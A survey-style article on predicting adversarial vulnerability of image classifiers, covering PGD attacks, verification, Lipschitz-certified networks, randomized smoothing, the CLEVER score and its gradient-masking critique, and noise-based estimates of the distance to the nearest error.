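# Predicting adversarial vulnerability from a model's behaviour near a data point

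## What does it mean to predict an adversarial failure?

An adversarial example is an input that lies close to one a machine-learning model handles correctly, but that someone has chosen to make the model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier that had recognised the object now names a different one. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists spam filters among the early targets, in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an efficient way to generate such inputs. Szegedy's group coined the name and showed that deep neural networks were vulnerable too.

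The usual way to find out whether an input is vulnerable is to attack it. Predicting the failure means inferring it from other evidence, such as how steeply the model's output changes around the input, how often random noise changes the prediction, or how the nearby training examples are labelled. One reason to do this is that attacking every new input takes too much computation for a system that has to answer in real time, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. The other reason is diagnosis, because a failure calls for a different response if the training data made it likely than if nothing in the data accounts for it.

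### Classifiers, distances and boundaries

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, which give 784 numbers that researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

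Whether two inputs are "close" depends on how distance is measured, and two measures are common. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The two measures can rank changes differently. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 but a Euclidean distance of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both measures.

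The neighbourhood, or ε-ball, of an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Ngnawé and colleagues measure distance by the largest change to any single colour value. They set ε = 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the prediction switches from one class to another, and the input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point on that boundary. The model is ε-robust at an input if its prediction stays the same throughout the ε-ball around that input; otherwise, the input has a robustness violation.

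*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input is a single number x. The training points 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 have label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 have label 1. A standard software library fits the rule "predict 1 if 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0", which puts the boundary at about 0.6946. The model classifies all five points correctly, but the point 0.7 has an input margin of only 0.0054, compared with about 0.295 for the point 0.4.

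Izza and Marques-Silva also prove that any classifier on real-valued inputs has violations unless it always gives the same answer. If it classifies two inputs differently, its prediction must switch somewhere on the straight line between them, and an input at that spot has a violation for every ε, however small. They conclude that certifying robustness is futile. That goes too far, because a proof that the prediction stays constant within 0.005 of the point 0.7 remains true whatever happens at 0.6946. But since every useful classifier has violations somewhere, the existence of one cannot by itself count as a defect.

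### Searching for a flip, and proving there is none

An attack is a search for a flip. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard attack, and most later work uses it. PGD tries to increase the loss, a number that grows as the model's scores shift away from the correct label. It starts at a point in the ε-ball, often a random one, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If the result lies outside the ε-ball, PGD moves it to the nearest point inside, and then repeats the process from there.

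Such a search can miss violations because it visits only a tiny fraction of an input's possible neighbours. Even a small MNIST image has more than 10²⁰⁰ of them, according to *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025). A successful attack proves that a violation exists, but a failed attack does not prove that there is none, so the share of test inputs that survive an attack is an upper bound on the share that are robust. Stronger attacks give tighter bounds. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses fell in a narrow band, which is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches would not do much better. They grant that isolated points with higher loss may still exist. A more common concern is that an attack is weak or badly implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, a shared test protocol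 for finding which implementations come closest to a model's real worst case.

Mądry and colleagues also used the attack as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on the training examples during training and teaches the model the correct labels for the perturbed versions. Formally, the developer seeks the parameters θ that minimise the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) that any allowed change δ can cause. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best models were over 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10. NIST notes that adversarial training requires extra computation and usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

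An ordinarily trained image classifier may have a violation near practically every input, so there is little point in predicting which inputs are vulnerable. Prediction is more useful for an adversarially trained model, where only some inputs are vulnerable.

A verifier tries to prove that no input in the ε-ball changes the network's predicted class, which an attack cannot do. The leading tool in the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over the ball. If those bounds rule out a change of class, the proof is complete. If they are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical task as one network, one input image, one ε and a time limit. The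 tool can prove that the class doesn't change, produce a counterexample, or run out of time. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

The share of inputs that a verifier proves safe is a lower bound on true robustness, and attacks give an upper bound. Mu and Lim observe that a substantial gap often remains between the two. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Even a counterexample can be inconclusive if it lies almost exactly on the decision boundary, because rounding differences between two computers may determine whether the prediction flips. The 2026 rules put such cases in a separate category.

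### A violation need not be a mistake

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that screens applicants to a graduate school. Suppose the school admits everyone with a grade of 8.5 or above, and two applicants are identical except that one has 8.49 and the other 8.51. The model rejects the first and accepts the second. For any ε of 0.02 or more, this is a robustness violation around both applicants, even though the model has applied the school's rule correctly. Any rule with a cut-off will separate some people whose grades are almost equal.

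Not all definitions in the research literature allow for this. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three in use. Each compares the model's prediction on the altered input with something different: its prediction on the original input, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the altered input. Only the last comparison detects mistakes in every case, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it. In practice researchers can seldom use it, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs (*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, 2019). Experiments therefore usually assume that a small enough change does not alter the true label. This assumption is safe for a photograph and a change of 8/255, but false for a grade near a cut-off.

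Diochnos and colleagues calculate how much the definitions can differ. In their setting, an input is a random string of bits, and the true rule has the form "yes, if these particular bits are all 1". If the rule involves ten bits and the model has learned it perfectly, about five bit changes are enough on average to flip the model's prediction, but no number of changes will make it wrong. If the rule instead involves two bits, and the model checks those two and eighteen others, a flip takes about ten changes on average. But three changes or fewer, on average, produce a string that the model gets wrong, because the right answer has become "yes" and the model still answers "no". A search for flips would miss that failure because the prediction doesn't change.

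It helps, then, to keep apart three questions that discussions of robustness often run together:

- Does a flip exist within ε of this input?
- How far away is the nearest flip?
- Is the flip an anomaly, meaning something the model ought not to do?

For the applicant with 8.49 and an ε of 0.05, the answers are yes, 0.01, and no.

The distance to the decision boundary, or input margin, is more informative than whether the prediction flips within a single ε, because it answers that question for every ε. Ngnawé and colleagues note that computing this distance exactly is intractable for deep networks in general. Researchers therefore estimate it by running an attack that searches for the closest flip and recording the distance to the one it finds. This estimate is an upper bound, since the true boundary may be nearer.

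Deciding whether a flip is an anomaly requires a standard from outside the model, such as a label, a known rule or an expert's opinion. In the five-point example, the model switches at 0.6946, but the training data fit a switch anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Whether the flip next to the point 0.7 is a fault depends on the position of the true dividing line, which the five points do not determine.

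### Two senses of "predictable"

A failure can be predictable from measurements of the model near the input. Someone who has the model but no further data can use the logit margin, how quickly the scores change, or how well the prediction holds up under random noise to estimate whether there is an input at which the prediction flips and how far away it is.

A violation can also be predictable from the labelled data near the input. If two training examples in the same ε-ball have different labels, any model that fits both must change its output somewhere between them, so a violation should be expected. Chandra and colleagues use this idea to sort violations by whether the training labels inside the ε-ball agree. (The "glitches" in their title are places where the output reverses direction and then reverses back as one feature rises slightly, which is a different phenomenon.) Nearby labels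 are evidence about whether a violation is an anomaly, but they can't settle the question because they can be wrong and are often sparse.

In the five-point classifier, a flip can be predictable from the model but not from the data. For the point 0.7 with ε = 0.01, the ball contains a flip, which can be predicted from the model's low score at 0.7, about 0.005 compared with 0.28 at 1.0. The data alone are not enough to predict it, because 0.7 is the only training point in the ball. If ε is 0.35, the ball also contains the training points 0.4, with label 0, and 1.0, with label 1, so the data alone are enough to predict a flip.

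Data can also shape failures less locally. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to patterns that help predict the label across an entire dataset but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Such a failure comes from the data even if every labelled neighbour of the input has the same label.

Which of these predictions is useful depends on who is using it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attackers who need one specific error from those who can exploit any error. Many attackers have no reason to keep their changes tiny. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can visibly crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate it. Similarly, NIST reports that researchers who examined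 100 real adversarial examples from a commercial phishing-page detector found cropping, masking and blurring, but no sign of gradient-based optimisation. For such attackers, the distance to the nearest input that flips the model's prediction is a poor guide to the danger.

An attacker also doesn't care whether the flip is an anomaly. The applicant with 8.49 can gain a place by getting one mark revised, even though the admission boundary is sensible. An engineer auditing the same model for faults would exclude that flip, and any others explained by the admission rule or the nearby labels, and investigate the rest.

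## What does smoothness near an input guarantee?

To predict a flip from the model alone, one can start with how far ahead the winning class is and how fast its lead can shrink as the input changes. If a class leads by 3 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 10 points per unit of distance, the input has to move at least 0.3 before another class catches up. A limit on how fast the lead can shrink therefore guarantees a minimum distance to any flip, but such a limit is hard to find for a real network.

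### The Lipschitz radius

Let F(x) be the score of the predicted class at x minus the score of one rival class. The rival catches up where F falls to zero. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L for which

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. Suppose the rival has caught up at x′. Then F(x′) is zero or less, so F has dropped by at least F(x) on the way there, and the inequality gives F(x) ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖. Dividing by L shows that x′ lies at a distance of at least F(x)/L. With F(x) = 3 and L = 10, no input closer than 0.3 can flip the prediction to that rival.

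Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, illustrate the argument with a cone. Two lines with slopes L and −L pass through the graph of F at x, and the graph must stay between them. The falling line reaches zero at a distance of F(x)/L from x, so the graph can't reach zero any closer to x than that.

In a classifier with many classes, each class other than the predicted one has its own radius, and the guarantee is the smallest of these. The class with the second-highest score may not have the smallest radius. For example, a class that trails by 4 points but can gain 20 points per unit of distance could match the predicted class's score at a distance of 0.2. A class that trails by only 3 points would need a greater distance if it can gain fewer than 15 points per unit.

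The constant L only has to hold near x. If L is 10 within a distance of 0.2 and unknown beyond that, the guarantee cannot extend beyond 0.2. For a smooth function, the local constant is the size of the largest gradient in the neighbourhood, measured as the gradient's ordinary length if distance is Euclidean, or as the sum of the absolute values of its entries if distance is ℓ∞.

The guarantee rules out a flip within the radius, but a small radius is not evidence of a nearby flip. Suppose the input is a single number and F(x) = 3 + sin(10x). At x = 0 the gap is 3 and the slope is 10, the steepest anywhere, so the guaranteed radius is 0.3. But F never falls below 2, so there is no flip at any distance. A steep function may be rising, or it may fall briefly and rise again. The radius equals the true input margin only when the gap shrinks at the full rate L all the way to the boundary. This happens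 in the five-point classifier, whose score is a straight line. At the point 0.7, dividing the score by the slope gives the true margin of 0.0054.

A large logit margin does not guarantee robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin of ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph and falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, an average loss of about 146 points per unit of distance. A second network, built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, is guaranteed to keep its prediction within about 0.24 of the same photograph. That radius corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, since the margin can shrink by up to √2 per unit of distance if the winning score falls while the rival's rises. The second network is therefore safer around this photograph,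 even though its margin is thirty times smaller. Even within a single model, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out, a Lipschitz constant does not ensure that inputs with larger logit margins lie farther from the decision boundary.

The bound gives no information for tree ensembles. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, such as a grade of 8.5, so the model's score is constant between thresholds and jumps at them. A jump of 2 points between 8.4999 and 8.5001 is a rate of 10,000 points per unit, and closer pairs give higher rates still, so no finite L exists to limit the size of a glitch. Measuring the slope at x would be misleading, because the slope is zero almost everywhere, which wrongly suggests that the model never changes its answer.

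### Networks with a known constant

Neural networks built from standard layers have a finite constant, with one exception discussed below, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training. A network is a chain of layers, so its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The product is a valid bound but usually far too high, because the network reaches it only if every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Ten layers that can each double a change give a product of 1,024, and a gap of 3 then guarantees a radius of only about 0.003.

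Developers can avoid this problem by fixing the constant before training. They restrict each matrix to be orthogonal, or nearly so, so that it rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them and the product is 1. They also choose a loss function that rewards large margins, because a network with a known constant and tiny margins would only produce tiny radii. After training, finding a guaranteed radius takes no more computation than one ordinary prediction.

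Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, is the exception because its output can change at an unlimited rate. Researchers have designed substitutes that limit this rate, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without requiring the network's Lipschitz constant. Earlier papers proposed the technique with looser guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and later work builds on their version.

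The method takes an existing classifier, f, and makes a new one, g, out of it. The answer of g at x is whichever class f returns most often for noisy copies of x, where each copy has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. To find the radius within which g cannot change its answer, Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
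2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true share of the vote, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate class and the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). If not, abstain.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a vote share into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of at least 90% therefore certifies a Euclidean radius of 0.64, and a share of at least 99% certifies 1.16.

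The proof is easiest with two classes. When x moves by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the candidate may lose votes. Among all base classifiers that give the candidate a vote share p at x, the candidate loses the most votes under one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. If p is 90%, this boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from x, and the candidate loses its majority exactly when the cloud's centre crosses it. The candidate therefore keeps its majority at least that far from x under any base classifier with the same vote share. Since the base classifier could have this flat boundary, nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote share alone.

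The formula is another Lipschitz radius. For any f, Φ⁻¹(vote share) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and it reaches zero when the share falls to one half. Dividing its value at the input, Φ⁻¹(p), by the Lipschitz constant 1/σ gives the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Averaging over noise creates this smoothness even if f lacks it, so the theorem also covers a tree ensemble, whose own scores change in jumps.

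The guarantee applies to g, not to f. Suppose f gives a wrong answer in a tiny region 0.01 away from x. Hardly any noisy copies of x land there, so the vote barely changes, and g can still have a certified radius of 0.64 even though f fails at 0.01. A developer who certifies g but deploys f because it runs faster has no guarantee for f.

Using g takes extra computation. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Full certification, with 100,000 copies, took 110 seconds per image. At that rate, all 50,000 images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). To reduce this time, *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates its predictions so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability. The number of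 copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the share stays just below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

A larger σ allows larger certified radii but destroys detail that f needs. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found that the best σ varies widely from image to image, so no single value does well at both small and large radii. Their method uses one smoothed model to choose σ for each input and another to classify it. They prove that the certificate holds if the chosen σ is constant within the certified ball. On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy at radius 0.75 by a relative 20% over earlier methods that adapt the noise, but prediction took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

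### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. The best deterministic results in the table below come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to two billion parameters. Distances are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

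| Dataset | Method | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | same network | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | same network | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network trained for larger radii (Hu and colleagues) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
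| ImageNet | randomized smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing in 2019 did better than the best Lipschitz network of 2026. But smoothing's certificates have a small chance of being wrong, and each takes 100,000 runs of the base classifier instead of one. Smoothing has improved since then, mainly because researchers now use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, to remove the noise before classifying. The denoiser still makes mistakes when the noise is strong. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle those mistakes, which raises certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

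These radii are small compared with the changes that experiments usually allow attackers to make. The usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 applies to each of an image's 3,072 colour values, so a Euclidean certificate would need a radius of about 1.74 to cover all such changes. That is four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. For most inputs and most changes of the size researchers worry about, no certificate establishes whether the prediction would hold or change.

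A certificate guarantees that a model's prediction stays the same throughout the ball, even if the model is confidently wrong at x.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

If a network was not designed to be smooth, one can try to measure the local constant by sampling. Weng and colleagues do this with a score called CLEVER. They draw 1,024 random points from a ball around x, compute the gradient of the score gap at each point, and keep the size of the largest gradient. They repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.

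The largest gradient in a finite sample is usually smaller than the true maximum, so Weng and colleagues extrapolate. A theorem in extreme-value statistics states that the maxima of large batches, if they settle into a stable distribution, follow one of three families of curves. Weng and colleagues fit one of these, the reverse Weibull, and use its finite upper end as their estimate of L. The CLEVER score is the gap divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball.

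If the estimate of L were always high enough, the score would never exceed the distance to any adversarial example. Weng and colleagues checked this against attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs. For two of the three networks, at most 4% of scores exceeded the Euclidean distance to an adversarial example the attacks had found. For the third, Inception-v3, 15% to 25% did, depending on the class the attack aimed for. They note that the excess was usually small, but any excess means the score was not a lower bound for that image. Their statistical tests had shown that the reverse Weibull curve fits the sampled maxima well on nearly all images, but a good fit can't rule out a steep region that the sample missed.

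Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, built a case where the sample misses every steep region. Under gradient masking, a model still has adversarial examples, but its gradients are useless for finding them because they vanish, point the wrong way or are too noisy. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes such a defence as exploiting a weakness of certain attacks without removing any adversarial examples.

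Goodfellow's example takes an ordinary vulnerable network and adds a first step that rounds every pixel value to one of about 255 levels. This hardly affects the predictions, since most image files store only 256 levels. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point has zero probability of landing on a jump. Every gradient that CLEVER samples is therefore zero, so the estimate of L is zero and the network gets the highest possible score, although it is about as vulnerable as before.

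CLEVER is only meant for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase has none. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep ramp, which gives the function a constant. The ramps can be narrow enough that any given number of random points will almost certainly miss them. A similar problem can arise by accident, because some units in a network flatten out for large inputs and the computer may round their tiny gradients to exactly zero. The score doesn't show when this has happened, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement has failed. Goodfellow concludes that CLEVER's estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

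The CLEVER team replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argue that their method avoids some kinds of masking because it samples points well away from x and uses the logits, which don't flatten out as the final probabilities do. They also stress that CLEVER is a tool for a network's own designers, who know about the rounding step that produces the staircase. The designers can run the rounding as usual but compute the gradient as if it left its input unchanged, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation.

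They tested this on a 121-layer network and 100 ImageNet images, masking gradients with either coarse rounding of the colours or JPEG compression. When the rival was the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer raised the score.

The reply deals only with masking that the user knows about. Goodfellow had already granted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knows what is hiding the gradients and removes it. His other complaint, that the method fails silently when the user doesn't know, still holds. The Inception-v3 results also still hold, and there the score was too high on a standard network with no staircase.

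### Proofs and estimates

A radius is proven if it is computed from a valid upper bound on L, obtained either by multiplying the layers' constants or by building the network to have a constant of 1. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN also give proofs, for one ε at a time. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about g, with a small, known chance of error for each input. CLEVER gives an estimate, because a finite sample of gradients can miss the steepest point, and the size of the resulting error can't be known in advance. The logit margin and the slope at x are weaker still, because they contain no information about the rest of the ball.

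Even with a valid proof, the guarantee can fail if the program miscalculates the radius. A common method for finding a matrix's largest stretching factor approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues also describe an audit of one published certifier that found exploitable errors in the code. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though the auditors could find adversarial examples within that distance.

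An estimate can still be useful without a guarantee. A score that is too high by a similar factor for every input would fail as a bound but still rank the inputs correctly from most to least vulnerable. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (Xu, Wang and Lu, 2026) uses an extension of CLEVER for this kind of ranking and explicitly does not offer it as a certified radius.

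## Do errors under random noise predict the nearest adversarial example?

Random noise gives another way to estimate the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example, without gradients or search. The method runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, as in randomized smoothing, and measures the fraction it misclassifies, called the noise error rate. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give a formula that converts this rate into a distance. They use it to argue that adversarial examples are no closer to ordinary images than the models' error rates on noisy images would predict.

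### From an error rate to a distance

The formula uses the flat-boundary model, which treats the decision boundary near the input as a plane. It also assumes that noise never changes the correct label, so every noisy copy beyond the plane counts as an error.

Suppose every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Nearly all of this noise moves the copy parallel to the plane, which has no effect on the prediction. Only the part that points straight at the plane matters. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so this part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If the plane is at distance d, a copy crosses it whenever that number exceeds d. The probability of this is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below t standard deviations. Setting this probability equal to the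 noise error rate μ and solving for d gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because Φ⁻¹ is negative for rates below one half.

In Ford and colleagues' example, σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The number of pixel values, n, does not affect this distance, but the noisy copies typically lie σ√n from the original. That is about 0.17 for three values, which is closer than the error, and about 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Even a network with a perfectly flat boundary can therefore handle 99% of random changes of length 5.54 correctly and still have an error 24 times closer.

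With p = 1 − μ, this is the certified radius from randomized smoothing. For the original model, it is only an estimate because it depends on the boundary being flat.

A rough count of errors is usually enough to estimate the distance to the nearest one. If the model gets 10 of 1,000 noisy copies wrong, the true error rate could reasonably be anything from 0.5% to 1.8%, but at σ = 0.1 the estimated distance only ranges from 0.26 to 0.21. Very low error rates are harder to measure because they require so many samples. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise, σ = 0.6, a distance above 5 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. In their experiments they therefore find the σ at which the model gets 1% of copies wrong, and the formula then gives a distance of 2.33σ.

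### How well the formula fits

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest error that PGD could find for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Some of the classifiers were trained normally, some were trained on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained. Most results fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

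Each plotted point gives the medians for a group of 50 images, so the plot shows that the formula works for typical images but is weaker evidence that it works for any single image. The attack searched only up to a distance of 1, so the plot cannot show larger distances. As with any attack, the measured distances are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Ford and colleagues also checked some images individually. For one CIFAR-10 image, the network classified 0.21% of noisy copies as a frog at σ = 0.04. PGD found an image classified as a frog at a distance of 0.159, while the paper gives the flat-boundary prediction as 0.081. Either the error rate or the prediction is probably a misprint, since the formula gives 0.11 for a rate of 0.21%, and 0.081 would correspond to a rate of 2.1%. In either case, the error was farther away than predicted. For another CIFAR-10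 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time. The formula predicts a distance of 0.11, and PGD found an error at 0.12.

The ImageNet check used a photograph of a panda. With σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle, which gives a predicted distance of 0.246. The attack found a poodle error at 0.189. When the attack could target any class, it found a much closer error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur. The noise error rate for one wrong class is therefore not enough to predict the distance to the nearest error of any kind. If the boundary with "indri" were a plane at 0.024, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. Ford and colleagues give the noise error rate only for the poodle, so it is unclear whether the noise also revealed the indri error or whether that boundary is far from flat.

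More direct evidence also suggests that noisy errors and adversarial examples belong to the same region. Ford and colleagues averaged many of the noisy copies that the network got wrong in the σ = 0.05 example. Each copy lies about 2.8 from the original image, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still got it wrong. Averaging cancels the noise that differs between copies and keeps what the errors have in common, a shift towards the boundary. Two-dimensional slices through the original image, a noisy error and a PGD error often showed both errors in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. Some slices looked different, for example when the two errors belonged to different classes.

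### A guarantee about noisy images

Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, bounds the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. If the model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, that median is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23.

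If the errors fill everything on one side of a plane, and that region contains 1% of the noise, widening it by 0.23 makes it contain half of the noise. By the theorem, regions bounded by a plane gain the least from widening among all regions that contain the same share of the noise. An error region of any other shape that contains 1% of the noise will therefore also contain at least half of it after the same widening.

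Ford and colleagues estimated the distance from noisy images to the nearest error by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five of their models, the distances were close to the theoretical maximum for the model's error rate in noise. Errors can therefore be moved much farther from noisy images only by reducing that error rate. To keep half of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 more than 0.5 away from any error, a model would need an error rate on such copies below about 3 in 10 million.

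The theorem doesn't cover the clean image at the centre of the noise. For example, a CIFAR-10 model could be right everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond that. At σ = 0.1, the distances of noisy copies from the clean image cluster tightly around 5.54, and about 1% of copies land beyond 5.71. A typical copy is then only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. The flat-boundary formula would have given 0.23 for the clean image. The formula can also overestimate the distance, if a tiny pocket of errors lies right beside the image and the noise almost never hits it.

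Accuracy under random noise can rank networks in the wrong order of adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network released by Mądry and colleagues, which resists small ℓ∞ changes much better than an ordinary network. In noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. The robust network seems to have learned to threshold each pixel, which removes the effect of small changes, but strong noise can push many pixels across the threshold. The comparison is not exact, because the formula concerns Euclidean distance and this network's robustness is to ℓ∞ changes. Ford and colleagues treat the network as an exception because its boundary is not close to flat.

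Noise tests did, however, expose defences that only mask gradients. These tests use no gradients, so masking cannot inflate a model's results. Ford and colleagues tried several published defences of this kind, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Why random draws seldom hit a nearby error

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples, because a classifier can withstand large random changes and still fail under tiny, deliberately chosen ones.

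Their simplest theorem also starts from a plane. Let the plane lie at distance ε from the input, and draw a point at random from the ball of radius δ around the input, where δ is at least ε. The probability that the point lies beyond the plane is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The bound follows from a comparison of volumes. The part of the ball beyond the plane fits inside half of a smaller ball, whose radius is √(δ² − ε²) by Pythagoras' theorem. In n dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so a slightly smaller radius means a much smaller volume when n is large. If δ is ten times ε, the smaller ball's radius is about 99.5% of the larger one's, and the bound is 49.5% in two dimensions but about one in ten million in 3,072 dimensions.

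Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network on each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked every correctly classified image and recorded the length of the shortest change that flipped the prediction. They then drew 2,000 random changes from balls with radii 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that length, and checked whether any of them also flipped it. The figures below are medians for test images over nine of these two-class problems.

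About 90% of the images were vulnerable to attack. Of those, only 0.17% changed predicted class under any of the 2,000 random draws at twice the attack length, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. At ten times, the share ranged from about 5% for deer and horses to 59% for dogs and trucks. On ImageNet, attacks succeeded on 94% of the images that ResNet50, a standard classifier, had classified correctly. Random draws at ten times the attack length changed the predicted class of 2.5% of those.

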